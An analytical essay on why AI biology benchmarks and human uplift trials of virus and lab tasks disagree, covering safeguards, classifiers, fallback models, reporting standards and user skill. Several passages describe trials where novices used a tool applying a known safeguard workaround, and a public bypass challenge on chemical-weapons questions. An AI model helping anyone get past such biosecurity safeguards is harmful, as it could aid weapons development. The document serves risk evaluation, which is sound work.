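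The protocols written with Claude Mythos Preview had an average of 4.3 critical failures and were significantly better than those of the six people who had only the internet. Even with trained biologists and the restrictions removed, nobody produced a complete protocol, and the best one had two critical failures.

Successive models are hard to compare in this trial. Participants with Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical failures, and those with the older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6. However, the Opus 4.5 group had four days to use their 16 hours, one day more than the others. The older model may have done better because of the extra day or by chance, since each of these groups had only ten people.

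### Which parts of the common picture hold

The claim that testers use an unrestricted model is true of Anthropic's benchmark scores, because Anthropic included a helpful-only version among those it tested, but it isn't true of all benchmark scores. The claim about expert prompting is right about the effort some developers put into elicitation and about who writes the questions, but wrong about zero-shot runs.

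On the trial side, the claim about safeguards is the weakest of the four. It fits the RAND trial and the one by Zhang and colleagues, but not OpenAI's 2024 study or Anthropic's trials. It only partly fits the trial by Hong and colleagues, where the classifiers were off. Novices with safeguarded models gained a great deal on computer-based tasks, while novices using models with classifiers off gained little in the laboratory. This is the opposite of what we would expect if safeguards were the main reason why trials find little benefit. The tasks were too different for this to prove that safeguards have no effect, but it does show that switching classifiers off isn't enough to produce a large uplift.

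The claim about unskilled users is the best supported. The largest laboratory trial used beginners, who had to decide what to ask and whether to believe the answers. But many trial participants had a four-hour course, an expert at hand or earlier experience with prompting, which a complete beginner would not have.

Time limits and tasks differ more between tests than model versions do, though they are often overlooked. Novices had up to an hour and a half per question in the Virology Capabilities Test and up to 156 hours in Hong and colleagues' laboratory study. The laboratory participants got less measurable help from AI despite having far more time, so it is hard to attribute the weak result to a short deadline alone. The change from answering questions to handling cells and DNA is a more plausible cause, although the laboratory participants might still have done better with more time.

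### What the STREAM standard asks developers to disclose

McCaslin and colleagues wrote the STREAM reporting standard after consulting 23 experts from governments, civil society, universities and AI companies. Its 28 criteria cover the threat a test is meant to help assess, how the test was built and scored, how the testers elicited the model's abilities, how the model and any human comparison group performed, and how the developer interpreted the results. A report earns one point for each criterion it meets and half a point for each it partly meets.

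Three of the criteria concern the model version, safeguards and prompting. A developer must say whether the version it tested was the one it later released. If it tested only an earlier version, full credit requires an estimate of how much that version's abilities differed from the released version's. McCaslin and colleagues ideally want results both with and without safeguards, because testing only with safeguards can make a model look less dangerous than it would be if someone bypassed them.

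STREAM also asks developers to report how hard the testers tried to get around the safeguards, what tools and additional software the model had, how many attempts it made, and any limits on computing time. For full credit, a developer must give enough detail on these points for an outsider to judge whether the testers got the model to perform as well as it could.

Other criteria would help with the problems in this comparison. Developers should state how many times they ran the test and report suitable summary figures, which McCaslin and colleagues expect will usually be the average and highest scores. If Anthropic had published the average as well as the highest score on the Virology Capabilities Test, readers could see how much the choice between them mattered. Developers should also describe the people in any human comparison group and explain how their test differed from the model's.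 This would reveal differences like the one between 15 minutes and an hour and a half.

Developers also change benchmarks, sometimes for good reasons. ProtocolQA, for example, is a multiple-choice LAB-Bench test about errors in laboratory protocols. OpenAI rewrote its questions as open-ended ones when it tested o3, to make the test harder and more realistic. STREAM asks developers to report such changes, because two scores under the same benchmark name may come from different tests.

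Some details could help an attacker, including how testers got around safeguards. A developer can leave these out of the public report without losing credit if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and that body confirms this in the report. The developer's own report must include all other information, even human scores that a benchmark's designers have published elsewhere.

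STREAM grades only the quality of the reporting, so a developer could earn full marks for a clear account of a badly designed benchmark. It also applies only to benchmarks. McCaslin and colleagues offer some preliminary guidance on human uplift studies in an appendix, but a report that meets all 28 criteria may still omit what a reader needs to know about a trial, such as how much training its participants had.

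## What safeguards do to the result

The most direct evidence about the effect of safeguards comes from a trial in which Anthropic gave similar people the same task but different versions of the model. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which explains the protections the company introduced that May, includes the results.

### Anthropic's three-group trial

Anthropic recruited 24 people with STEM backgrounds but no biology experience and gave them up to 16 hours to write a detailed plan for acquiring an infectious virus. Eight had only internet search tools, eight had a helpful-only model, and eight had a safeguarded model with a tool that applied a known workaround for its safeguards. People with extensive biosecurity experience graded the plans against a rubric written in advance.

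The helpful-only group did significantly better than the other two. The group with the workaround did about as well as the internet group, with no statistically significant difference between them.

Anthropic confirmed that participants could use the workaround to get responses about virology, and staff helped anyone who reported errors. These novices therefore received relevant material from a capable model but gained nothing measurable over a search engine. Anthropic concluded that the workaround significantly degraded the model's abilities, so using it was not equivalent to removing the safeguards.

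The trial had only eight people in each group. By a standard calculation, a trial that small has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 1.5 standard deviations, which is very large, so it could have missed a moderate benefit from the workaround. The evidence for the helpful-only group's advantage is stronger because the difference was large enough to detect, though small studies that find a significant effect tend to exaggerate its size.

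Anthropic also gave the third group three days to finish and the others two, because technical problems initially kept the third group from using the model and the tool properly. The extra day should have helped, which makes the group's poor result more striking, but the early problems may have left participants with less time and patience. Anthropic warns against assuming that every workaround degrades a model this much.

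All the participants were novices, so the trial doesn't show how much skilled users would have lost. It also had no group using the safeguarded model alone, though such a group would presumably have done no better than the group with the workaround.

A public challenge that Anthropic ran on an earlier set of classifiers also suggests that workarounds reduce the quality of answers. Testers tried to get a guarded model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons, and Anthropic scored the answers for detail. On seven of the eight questions, the answers that passed were less detailed on average than a helpful-only model's. Across all eight, they averaged about 4.8 points, against the helpful-only model's 7.0. This gap probably overstates the loss, because testers moved on as soon as an answer passed and the scoring rewarded details that often appeared in the helpful-only model's answers.

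### Why silence about safeguards is weak evidence

Zhang and colleagues concluded almost the opposite about safeguards. In their trial of novices on computer-based biology tasks, 89.6% of participants with access to models gave no indication of difficulty overcoming the safeguards. The researchers infer that current safety techniques "hardly even mitigate" dangerous use of models in biology.

The 89.6% comes from participants' written notes, not from a survey question. After each task, participants wrote at least a paragraph about how it had gone. A language model then labelled these notes, using one label for any struggle with refusals or safety filters. It applied that label to 10.4% of participants with models, and the 89.6% is the rest of that group. The paper's abstract states that these people "reported little difficulty", but many of them may not have mentioned safeguards.

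The researchers' suggested topics for the notes did not mention safeguards, but they did include times when participants had felt stuck or found a model unhelpful or frustrating. Someone who had spent an hour fighting refusals would have had a good reason to write about it, so the lack of such accounts is some evidence that this was uncommon. But a participant who got past two refusals by rewording the question might not have mentioned them.

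The labelling also looks unreliable. The labelling model applied a separate label, for refusals by a language model, to 24.7% of participants with models and 22.1% of those without, who had no model that could refuse them. Some of the second group may have broken the rules and used one, or the labelling model may have misread their notes, but either way the label is a poor measure of refusals.

It is also unclear whom the percentages describe. They fit a total of 77 participants with models, but the whole study had only 57. Some people may have been counted more than once, for example if they worked on several benchmarks.

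Even perfect labelling would miss a safeguard that the user didn't notice. Suppose a model instructed not to help with sourdough tells someone with a flat loaf that "fermentation depends on many factors". The user has received an answer rather than a refusal, but still doesn't know that the starter was too weak. The novices in Anthropic's trial who used the workaround may have been in a similar position, because they got answers about virology but their plans were no better than those of people with only the internet.

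The accuracy scores are stronger evidence for Zhang and colleagues' view than the notes are. Access to safeguarded models raised novices' accuracy about 3.4-fold, so the safeguards left a large benefit in place. But the trial had no helpful-only group, so it can't show how much larger the benefit would have been without them.

Part of the difference between the two trials may come from the models. Anthropic noted in May 2025 that developers did not yet normally protect their models with classifiers. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, participants sent 33.5% of their messages to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and few used Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had released with its new classifiers. When the researchers ran four models on the long virology task without human users, two refused most or all of the prompts.

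A person who can choose among several models may need only one of them to answer. The 89.6% therefore reflects the experience of using a selection of 2025 models on these tasks, and is weak evidence of how well the strictest safeguards of the time worked.

### Two trials from 2024

The 2024 RAND trial is the clearest early case of people using public models that could refuse their requests. Plans made with one of its two models scored slightly lower than plans made with only the internet, and plans made with the other scored slightly higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. Because the models refused some requests, the trial alone can't show whether they lacked useful knowledge or safeguards blocked it.

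OpenAI's GPT-4 study from the same year used a research version of the model with fewer restrictions and also found no statistically significant benefit. On ten-point scales, access to the model raised experts' scores by an average of 0.88 points for accuracy and 0.82 for completeness. Students' scores rose by 0.25 for accuracy and 0.41 for completeness.

If only the experts had the research version of GPT-4, the study could not separate the effect of expertise from the effect of the version. Experts may have gained more because they knew what to ask and could recognise a good answer, but their advantage could equally have come from fewer refusals.

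Neither trial shows that safeguards are unimportant for today's models. Safeguards can only withhold help that a model is able to give. Suppose the internet group scores 4.0 and people with an unrestricted model score 4.3. If people whose model refuses everything use the internet instead, safeguards can lower the score by at most 0.3 points. If a better model raises the unrestricted score to 7.0, safeguards can lower it by up to 3.0 points. The loss could be slightly greater if people waste time arguing with the model first.

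Fewer restrictions made no obvious difference in 2024, but the helpful-only group did much better in 2025, possibly because the models had improved in the meantime and safeguards had more to block. The trials used different tasks and scoring, so they can't confirm this explanation.

### Harmless tasks and blocked questions

Safeguards should rarely interfere with the harmless tasks that researchers use in laboratory trials. Refusal training and classifiers respond to what a user asks and what the model is about to answer, and a trial participant's question about keeping human cells alive looks the same as a medical student's.

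A trial with harmless tasks comes close to measuring what people could do without safeguards, even if participants use the public version of a model. But it can't show how much the safeguards would hinder someone doing the dangerous version of the same work. Hong and colleagues turned the classifiers off in their laboratory trial, so their trial also can't show how often classifiers would have interrupted the harmless version.

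Biology benchmarks are a different matter, because many of their questions come much closer to dangerous work. Before releasing its new protections in 2025, Anthropic checked how much material from several tests its classifiers would block:

| Test | Share blocked |
|---|---|
| Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark | 64.6% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 72.3% |
| Anthropic's own uplift trial on planning an attack | 100% |

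Anthropic had not expected the classifiers to block everything in the first two tests, because the tests' designers deliberately left out the most hazardous information. That omission makes these tests stand-ins too. The classifiers still blocked almost three-quarters of the Virology Capabilities Test.

Even ordinary biology can set off a classifier. In another experiment, Anthropic retrained its classifiers to resist newly discovered workarounds, and the false-alarm rate on biology questions from GPQA, a graduate-level science test, rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic thinks the classifiers had probably begun to block more general biology, and that further training on harmless examples could reduce the problem. Researchers who run a trial on harmless tasks with a public model should therefore count interruptions rather than assume there were none.

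Blocking on this scale could change the meaning of a benchmark score. Suppose a model would answer half of the Virology Capabilities Test correctly without classifiers. If the classifiers block 72.3% of the questions and testers mark those as wrong, the model can answer only the remaining 27.7%. If these are as difficult on average as the rest, it would score about 0.14. Expert virologists averaged 0.221, so the model would score below them despite being able to answer more than twice as many questions correctly.

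### When another model answers

In June 2026, Anthropic released a new model in two forms with the same parameters. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small number of trusted partners with the relevant safeguards lifted, while Claude Fable 5 went to the public with additional classifiers for biology and other sensitive subjects. When one of these classifiers is triggered in Anthropic's apps, an older, less capable model (Claude Opus 4.8 at release) answers instead, and the app tells the user.

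When developers connect their own software to Fable 5, Anthropic by default blocks requests flagged by its safeguards and returns a reason, but developers can choose to have another model, such as Opus 4.8, answer instead. Two testers could therefore give Fable 5 the same biology questions, with one recording refusals and the other recording answers from Opus 4.8.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, Anthropic reports scores of 0.56 for Mythos 5 and 0.47 for Opus 4.8. The Mythos 5 score comes from an earlier helpful-only version, not the version that partners received. The table below shows a hypothetical case in which half of the questions trigger Fable 5's classifiers and both halves are equally hard for each model.

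| How testers treat the questions that trigger the classifiers | Score |
|---|---|
| Turn the classifiers off | 0.56 |
| Exclude the blocked questions | 0.56 |
| Let Opus 4.8 answer | 0.515 |
| Mark the blocked questions as wrong | 0.28 |

All four scores could appear under the same benchmark and model name. The third score is also an optimistic estimate, because the public version of Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards and might block some of the questions passed to it.

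Anthropic reports life-science benchmark scores for Mythos 5, not Fable 5, so they don't show what the public gets when a classifier intervenes. It does compare the models directly on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a coding test, where Mythos 5 scored 88.0%, Fable 5 84.3% and Opus 4.8 82.7%. In 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts, a safeguard intervened and Opus 4.8 took over for the rest of the task.

Fable 5 scored 3.7 points less than Mythos 5, but the gap would have been only about 1.1 points if Opus 4.8 had performed at its usual level in those 20.9% of attempts. Opus 4.8 may have struggled to take over work that another model had started, or the affected tasks may have been unusually hard for it. Some of the extra loss may also be chance. The results could be different for biology tasks, especially single questions, where there is no half-finished work to take over.

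Some benchmarks can't sensibly measure the public version. Anthropic gives no separate Fable 5 score for ProgramBench, which requires a model to rebuild a program from its compiled form, because the cybersecurity classifiers block that task. A biology benchmark made entirely of sensitive questions would have the same problem, because its score would mostly reflect the classifiers and the fallback model.

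Fallback can also make a score out of date even if Fable 5 does not change. Anthropic's apps pass blocked requests to the most recent Opus model, so a new Opus could raise the public product's biology score. In an uplift trial lasting several weeks, participants might begin with one fallback model and finish with another, so researchers would need to record which model gave each answer.

Safeguards can still affect a helpful-only score. Anthropic observed that the helpful-only version of Mythos 5 considered refusing, or underperformed, on a small fraction of sensitive biology tasks, but judged that this did not significantly affect its conclusions. It also expected this version and the final model to have similar abilities relevant to risk, but did not compare them directly. Helpful-only training can itself change a model's ability, as it may have done with OpenAI's o1.

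### When the version widens or narrows the gap

The gap is the model-alone score minus the assisted score (M − A), so using a different version of the model changes the gap only if it changes one score more than the other.

The gap between benchmark and trial results widens when testers give the benchmark to a helpful-only model, trial participants use a safeguarded one, and the task triggers the safeguards. If Anthropic had run its three-group trial with only the internet group and the group with the workaround, then compared the result with a helpful-only model's high benchmark score, it might have concluded that novices couldn't use the model's knowledge. The helpful-only group showed that novices could use a good deal of it when the model gave full answers.

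The gap narrows when safeguards lower the benchmark score but people in the trial can get around refusals by using another model. For example, if four models would each score 0.60 on a task but two refuse to attempt it, the four average 0.30 when testers mark refusals as zero. A novice who tries all four can ignore the two that refuse and might score 0.50 with the others. The novice then appears to outperform the models by 0.20, although the models would be ahead by 0.10 without refusals.

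In the long virology task that Zhang and colleagues set, novices with models scored higher than the average for the models alone. Refusals were part of the reason, but the novices also had the key paper, and the researchers did not mark people and models on exactly the same criteria. Excluding the refusals alone would still leave the novices with an easier task.

Which version of a model is tested has little or no effect on the result when the task doesn't trigger safeguards. This probably applies to most of the laboratory work in Hong and colleagues' trial. Replacing their classifiers-off models with helpful-only ones probably wouldn't have raised the completion rate to what forecasters expected, because a model is unlikely to refuse requests for help with harmless cell culture. A more capable model might have helped, but that is a different change from removing safeguards.

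Safeguards can also greatly reduce the uplift without changing the gap. Suppose people score 0.20 with only the internet and 0.50 with an unrestricted model, and the model scores 0.60 alone. The observed uplift is 0.30, and the gap between the model's score and the assisted score is 0.10. If safeguards lower both of those scores by 0.20, the observed uplift falls to 0.10 while the gap stays the same. Testing the same version of the model in the benchmark and the trial would make their results easier to compare, but we could not tell from their agreement how much help the safeguards had removed.

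## Prompting skill, training and time

Even an unrestricted model helps only people who can get an answer out of it and use that answer. When people using a model score lower than the model does alone, the usual explanation is "poor prompting". That phrase covers three different failures, and prompting lessons would mainly help with one.

### Asking, recognising and passing on

Suppose several bakers have flat loaves because their sourdough starters are weak. One doesn't mention the starter in her question, so the model identifies the oven as the cause. Another asks a better question and gets a list of four possible causes, but doesn't recognise that the weak starter is the right one. A third recognises it but leaves it off the answer sheet. In a real kitchen, the baker would also have to feed the starter properly, just as someone in a wet lab would have to carry out the procedure by hand.

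Let q be the share of sessions in which the model gives the user the right answer, and r the share of those sessions in which the user submits it. In the remaining sessions the user may still get there some other way, with probability s. The assisted score is then:

A = qr + (1 − q)s

Bad asking lowers q. Failing to recognise a good answer lowers r, and so does failing to pass it on.

### Where users lost the answer in a medical trial

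Researchers have measured these stages in medicine. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, recruited 1,298 UK adults and gave each one or two written scenarios about someone who feels ill. Participants had to name the medical conditions they suspected and choose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some could use one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

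When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group did significantly better than the people using models, with 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition, so access to a model appears to have made people worse at identifying conditions. Models alone chose the right action in 56.3% of cases, and people with models did so in fewer than 44.2%, about the same as the control group.

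The researchers also searched the conversations for relevant conditions and found one in 65.7% of those with GPT-4o, 67.0% with Llama 3 and 73.2% with Command R+, an average of about 69%. The share with a relevant condition therefore fell by about 26 percentage points between the full scenario and the conversation, and by at least another 34 between the conversation and the user's final answer.

If users never found a relevant condition without the model's help, q was 0.69 and r was at most 0.50. If they had asked perfectly, q would have risen to 0.95 and the assisted score from about 34% to about 47%. If they had asked no better but used every relevant suggestion, the score would have risen to 69%. But some users must have found conditions by themselves, as the control group did, so the true r was even lower and the loss after the conversation mattered even more.

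Both the users and the models contributed to the 26 points. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out necessary information, and in seven of those the user mentioned more symptoms later. But the models also misinterpreted messages and gave inconsistent advice. Two users sent very similar descriptions of a bleed around the brain. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

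After the conversation, users' main problem seems to have been recognizing which of the suggested conditions were correct. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Users listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, so their lists were only slightly more accurate than the models' suggestions as a whole. Because one relevant condition was enough for success on the main measure, a user who copied out every suggestion would have succeeded about 69% of the time.

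Bean and colleagues had a second model play the user, which could save a developer the cost of recruiting people. The simulated users scored higher than the real ones, and their results only weakly predicted the real users' results, so a simulated novice is a poor way to estimate r.

The percentages probably don't carry over to biology. The models were older than those in the 2025 biology trials, and each participant had access to only one. But the trial shows that a large gap between M and A can arise mostly after the model has given a good answer.

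### Novices against the models they used

In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, novices with models did much worse than models alone on some biology tests and slightly better on others.

| Test | Models alone (M) | Novices with models (A) | Gap (M − A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology test | 0.492 | 0.253 | 0.239 |
| LAB-Bench | 0.605 | 0.422 | 0.183 |
| Human pathogen test | 0.411 (average model) | 0.413 | −0.002 |
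| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.211 (best model) | 0.278 | −0.067 |

The models earned these scores with zero-shot prompts, so a novice who pasted each question into the same model and copied out the reply should have scored about the same without any prompting skill. Expert prompting might have raised both scores, but the lack of it can't explain why the novices scored lower than the models on the first two tests.

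Part of the shortfall may come from the choice of model, because participants didn't know which model was best and spread their messages over many. Zhang and colleagues cite 0.492 and 0.605 as examples of the best model's lead. On Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of questions at the edge of expert knowledge, the best model scored 0.211 and the average model only 0.107. On the human pathogen test, the novices nearly tied with the average model, so the best model presumably did better than they did there too.

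Some participants also asked models for something other than the answer. One person on the molecular biology test described having a model write a procedure, then checking which of the listed options appeared in it. This is a reasonable way to learn, but the procedure might omit a correct option. Asking the model which options were right would have been simpler and probably more accurate.

The scoring also penalized people for changing a model's answer, because an answer on the molecular biology test earned credit only if every option was right. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with six options each, getting 48 completely right and making a single mistake in each of another 24. A novice then changes one randomly chosen option in half of all the answers. This spoils 24 of the 48 correct answers. It also repairs about two of the answers with a single mistake, because the novice changes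 12 of those and has a one-in-six chance of picking the option that was wrong each time. The score falls from 48 to 26. The novices in the trial could therefore have lost about half of the models' score without ignoring the models.

Real novices had trouble telling good answers from bad ones, although they don't make changes at random. Across the tests, among participants who said they were 100% confident, those with models were right only about 45% of the time, and those with only the internet about 35%. Models therefore improved people's judgement of their own answers, but that judgement still wasn't good.

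All of these comparisons rest on few answers. If about one novice with models answered each of the 40 molecular biology questions, chance alone could move the novices' score by roughly 13 points in either direction, well short of the 24-point gap. On LAB-Bench, where the study used 28 questions, the same calculation gives 18 points, as large as the gap on that benchmark.

The comparison on Humanity's Last Exam is the weakest of the four. Zhang and colleagues suggest that novices beat the models because going back and forth with a model is especially valuable on open-ended tasks. But the study used only 18 of the exam's questions, and the novices' score of 0.278 is what five right answers would give. Four would give 0.222, almost the same as the best model's score. A few participants also found exam questions online in full, which led the researchers to stop collecting data on the exam early.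 The paper also describes the format inconsistently, once as choosing a single answer and once as writing a short one.

### Whether novices should defer to the model

Zhang and colleagues observe that participants who deferred more to the models tended to do better, though they don't give a figure. This fits their other results, in which novices with only the internet answered about 5% of questions correctly overall, while models alone often scored 40% or more. Overruling the model helps only if novices are right more often than the model on the answers they change, and few novices could have managed that.

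According to a language model's labels of their notes, 83.1% of participants verified a model's output at least once, and 51.9% expressed doubt about which of several models to believe. One participant on the Virology Capabilities Test described a disagreement between Claude and Gemini about a possible answer, and checked other sources to settle it. But someone who can't follow those sources may choose between the two models largely by guessing.

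Deference might not cause the better scores, because the difficulty of the question could explain both. On an easy question, the models all give the same correct answer, and the novice has no reason to object. On a hard one, the models give different answers, so the novice hesitates, and the answer is often wrong whatever the novice does. Researchers could test this by telling a randomly chosen half of the participants to submit the model's answer unless they find a definite error in it.

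Even if deferring to the model helps on these tests, it's good advice only where the model is usually right. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, models often recommended the wrong components for assembling DNA, and a novice who always followed their advice would have ordered them.

Even experts can do worse with an AI model than the model does alone. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists with AI help read chest X-rays no better than radiologists without it, and both groups did worse than the AI alone. In another study, doctors with a language model were only marginally better at diagnosis than doctors without one, and the model alone beat both groups. The participants knew their subject and could ask precise questions, so they probably didn't do worse because they lacked the right vocabulary.

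Participants may also be poor judges of what helps them. After each task, Zhang and colleagues asked which kind of help had been most useful. The most common answer was explanations of concepts, with 35% of responses, and only 12% named error detection. Yet their analysis of the written responses suggests that models increased the correction of major errors by 37 percentage points, with no clear change in how often people explained their reasoning independently. The interval around the 37-point estimate is very wide, from 6 to 67 points, but the result is still a reason not to design a training course around what users say they like.

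### Usage and training in the laboratory

Over the eight weeks of Hong and colleagues' trial, participants' use of the models ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. The average was 23 prompts a day. About 40% of participants never uploaded an image, although the four-hour course had covered this and a photograph might have helped a model diagnose a failed experiment. That percentage may be too high, because the records from Claude didn't include uploaded files, so it counts only images sent to OpenAI's and Google's models.

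Heavier users were not clearly more successful. Hong and colleagues tested this for cell culture, the one task in the core sequence that many people completed. The odds of success were 1.39 times as high for each standard deviation of extra tokens per session (95% confidence interval 0.71 to 2.73), and 0.95 times as high for uploaded images (0.59 to 1.52). The researchers conclude that the data are evidence against a simple relationship in which more use brings better results.

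The intervals are too wide to conclude much from them. The interval for tokens runs from moderate harm to a substantial benefit. The models also gave fairly good instructions for cell culture, so the result is weak evidence about tasks such as DNA assembly, where getting a correct answer may have taken more skill.

A bigger difficulty is that participants chose how much to use the models, and people who struggle have more reason to ask for help. In the invented example below, heavy use helps everyone, but slow learners are more likely to be heavy users.

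| | Light users who succeed | Heavy users who succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick learners | 21 of 30 (70%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |
| Slow learners | 4 of 10 (40%) | 18 of 30 (60%) |
| Everyone | 25 of 40 (62.5%) | 26 of 40 (65%) |

Heavy use raises success by 10 points for quick learners and 20 points for slow ones, yet the two columns are almost equal in the bottom row. A researcher who saw only that row would conclude that using the model more makes no difference.

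Usage is also a poor proxy for training, because someone who sends 50 vague messages uses more tokens than someone who sends two good ones. Everyone in the trial took the same course, so the data can't show whether it helped or whether a longer one would. Hong and colleagues suspect that using the models well takes more expertise than participants had, and suggest stronger and more frequent training in future trials. That is plausible, but only a trial that randomly assigns people to different amounts of training could confirm it.

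The data on participants' previous experience with language models are also inconclusive. If a lack of practice had held participants back, models should have helped experienced users more. The estimate for cell culture was in the opposite direction, but it wasn't statistically significant, and participants had rated their own experience. A test of non-verbal reasoning predicted success better. Each standard deviation increase in score was associated with about 1.9 times the odds of success, and the relationship was similar with and without models. Skill at solving unfamiliar problems seems to have mattered at least as much as experience with chatbots.

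Between the second week and the eighth, participants with models became less convinced that the models were helping them, while those without models became more convinced that a model would have helped. Both groups reported similar levels of effort and frustration, so the tasks probably didn't cause the difference. The model group may have been learning where the models were unreliable, a useful skill that wouldn't by itself give them the right answer.

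Training could still close much of the gap if it focused on the right stage. A course that teaches people to write better prompts raises q. To raise r, a course would have to teach them when to trust an answer, how to get a model to explain where its answer might be wrong, and how to check a claim without knowing the field. For laboratory work, it would also have to teach hands-on skills, which would make it partly a biology course.

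### Whether agents reduce the need for skill

An agent is a model that works through a task with tools such as web search and code, without a person directing each step. If agents become good enough, a novice might only need to state the goal.

Agents should help most when users don't know what to ask for or which details to give. In Zhang and colleagues' long virology task, the models that didn't refuse had web access and consistently found suitable literature by themselves. A user of an ordinary chatbot might have had to know that such literature existed and ask for it. An agent can also ask the user for missing details, and in Bean and colleagues' trial, questions like this revealed some of what patients had left out.

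On a computer task, an agent can also submit the finished file itself. In a wet lab, a person has to carry out the agent's answer unless the agent controls the equipment. Someone also still has to notice a problem, such as cells that look unhealthy, before the agent can explain it.

Users' ability to recognize mistakes is harder to predict. A user who receives finished work has fewer chances to spoil it, which would have helped on the molecular biology test, but also fewer chances to notice a mistake. An agent that tests its own work could reduce this problem, but a novice would still have to decide whether to believe the agent's report that the work had passed.

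People must also choose to use the tool. Participants in Zhang and colleagues' trial used Gemini Deep Research, an early product of this kind, in 37.5% of tasks. The researchers had rationed it and advised participants to use it sparingly, so the low figure doesn't necessarily mean they found it unhelpful.

Hong and colleagues caution against applying their results to models with extra software built around them. The METR post about the trial adds that many users learn slowly how to get the most from a model, and that outside developers may need months to build useful tools on top of it. A trial that begins soon after a model's release could therefore underestimate how much the same model will help a year later.

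Better agents wouldn't necessarily make benchmark and trial results agree. Tools that let a novice do more also let the model do more alone, so M and A could rise together.

### What happens as people get more time

Zhang and colleagues asked participants every 30 minutes for their best answer and their confidence in it. On most of the tests, scores rose over the session for people with models and hardly changed for people with only the internet. The long virology task was again an exception, with the model group's scores falling slightly over time. Scale AI, which ran the study with SecureBio, also reports in its summary that the advantage of having models often grew as people spent longer on a task.

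One would expect this if the internet group was stuck while people with models kept asking better questions. But participants could stop once they had made no progress since the last checkpoint. If the later averages include only those who continued, some of the apparent improvement could come from a change in who was still working.

In the laboratory, people took an average of 33.3 days to succeed at cell culture with models and 39.3 days without, a six-day difference with a confidence interval from about one day to 11. People had 53 days in which they could attempt the task, and anyone who never succeeded was counted as taking all 53. The six-day lead therefore combines faster work with a higher success rate.

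In cell culture, half of the model group had succeeded by day 31 and half of the internet group by day 45. The model group also needed fewer attempts, typically three instead of four. On the introductory task of measuring small volumes, half of the model group had succeeded by day two and half of the internet group by day three, and the model group typically needed five attempts instead of eight. The two groups did not differ significantly in speed on the other three tasks.

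These dates suggest that participants had less time than the total of 156 hours implies. They could attempt to produce a virus only after succeeding at cell culture. A person in the internet group who succeeded on day 45 had about eight days left, while one in the model group who succeeded on day 31 had about 22. The extra time may have helped the model group at virus production, where its success rate was about 1.5 times as high, but the interval, from 0.7 to 3.3, is also consistent with no advantage. A longer trial would probably have let more people in both groups finish.

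The model group's lead on 21 of the 22 steps also suggests that more time could have helped, because more of its members were partway through a task when the trial ended and some might have finished. However, the 21 leads are not independent evidence. Each step of a task requires passing the one before it, so a group that gets more people started will tend to stay ahead for several steps. Being further along also doesn't help someone who has reached a step they can't do. The model group lost its lead at the last step of DNA assembly, where extra weeks would have helped only if people could eventually find their mistakes.

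More time can make the uplift look larger or smaller, depending on how researchers express it. Suppose a person with only the internet has a 5% chance of succeeding in any week, and a person with a model has a 10% chance. These chances are invented and stay constant, so the model is as helpful in the last week as in the first.

| Length of trial | Internet only | With a model | Difference | Ratio |
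|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 5% | 10% | 5 points | 2.0 |
| 8 weeks | 34% | 57% | 23 points | 1.7 |
| 26 weeks | 74% | 94% | 20 points | 1.3 |
| 52 weeks | 93% | Nearly 100% | 7 points | 1.1 |

Between the first week and the eighth, the difference between the groups more than quadruples while the ratio falls. The difference grows because the model group gains 47 points and the internet group gains 29. The model group would have needed to gain 58 points, twice the internet group's gain, to keep the ratio at 2.0. In general, extra time raises the difference and lowers the ratio whenever the model group gains more points than the internet group, but fewer than the internet group's gain multiplied by the starting ratio. Eventually almost everyone in both groups succeeds, and the difference shrinks too.

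Zhang and colleagues' computer-based tests mostly followed a different pattern. The internet group's scores stayed flat while the model group's rose, so both the difference and the ratio between them grew. The cell culture results are closer to the table, because people without models kept succeeding as the weeks went by. By day 31, half of the model group and fewer than half of the internet group had succeeded. By the end of the trial, 68.8% of the model group and 55.3% of the internet group had.

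A developer that judges risk by a ratio, as Anthropic did with its fivefold threshold, should therefore choose the length of its trial carefully. With the chances in the table, a trial of any length would show less than a threefold uplift. Yet after eight weeks, 23 more people in every hundred would have succeeded because of the model.

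## What remains when conditions are matched

In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, the classifiers were off, the tasks were harmless, and participants had some training in prompting and up to 156 hours to work. Safeguards are therefore a poor explanation for the weak result, and lack of time explains at most part of it. The remaining possible explanations are chance, bad advice from the models, participants' lack of practical skill, and the difference between answering a written question and working out what to ask.

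### What forecasters expected

The expected 15-point uplift was a forecast of this particular trial. Before the results came in, Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what share of novices in each trial group would complete all three core tasks. The forecasters had presumably allowed for inexperienced users and an eight-week limit, so those conditions can explain the 16.4-point divergence only if the forecasters misjudged their effect.

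| | Internet group | Model group | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% | 8 points | 2.0 |
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% | 10 points | 1.3 |
| All forecasters' median forecast | 12% | 27% | 15 points | 2.25 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points | 0.79 |

The virologists' forecasts were furthest from the actual success rates, perhaps because they found it hard to imagine failing at techniques they use every day. But their two forecasts imply that models would multiply the success rate by about 1.3, close to the 1.32 that Hong and colleagues later estimated for the core tasks in their pooled analysis. The superforecasters came closest to the actual success rates, but they expected models to double the rate. The virologists' match may be a coincidence, since there were only 17 of them and the pooled estimate is very uncertain.

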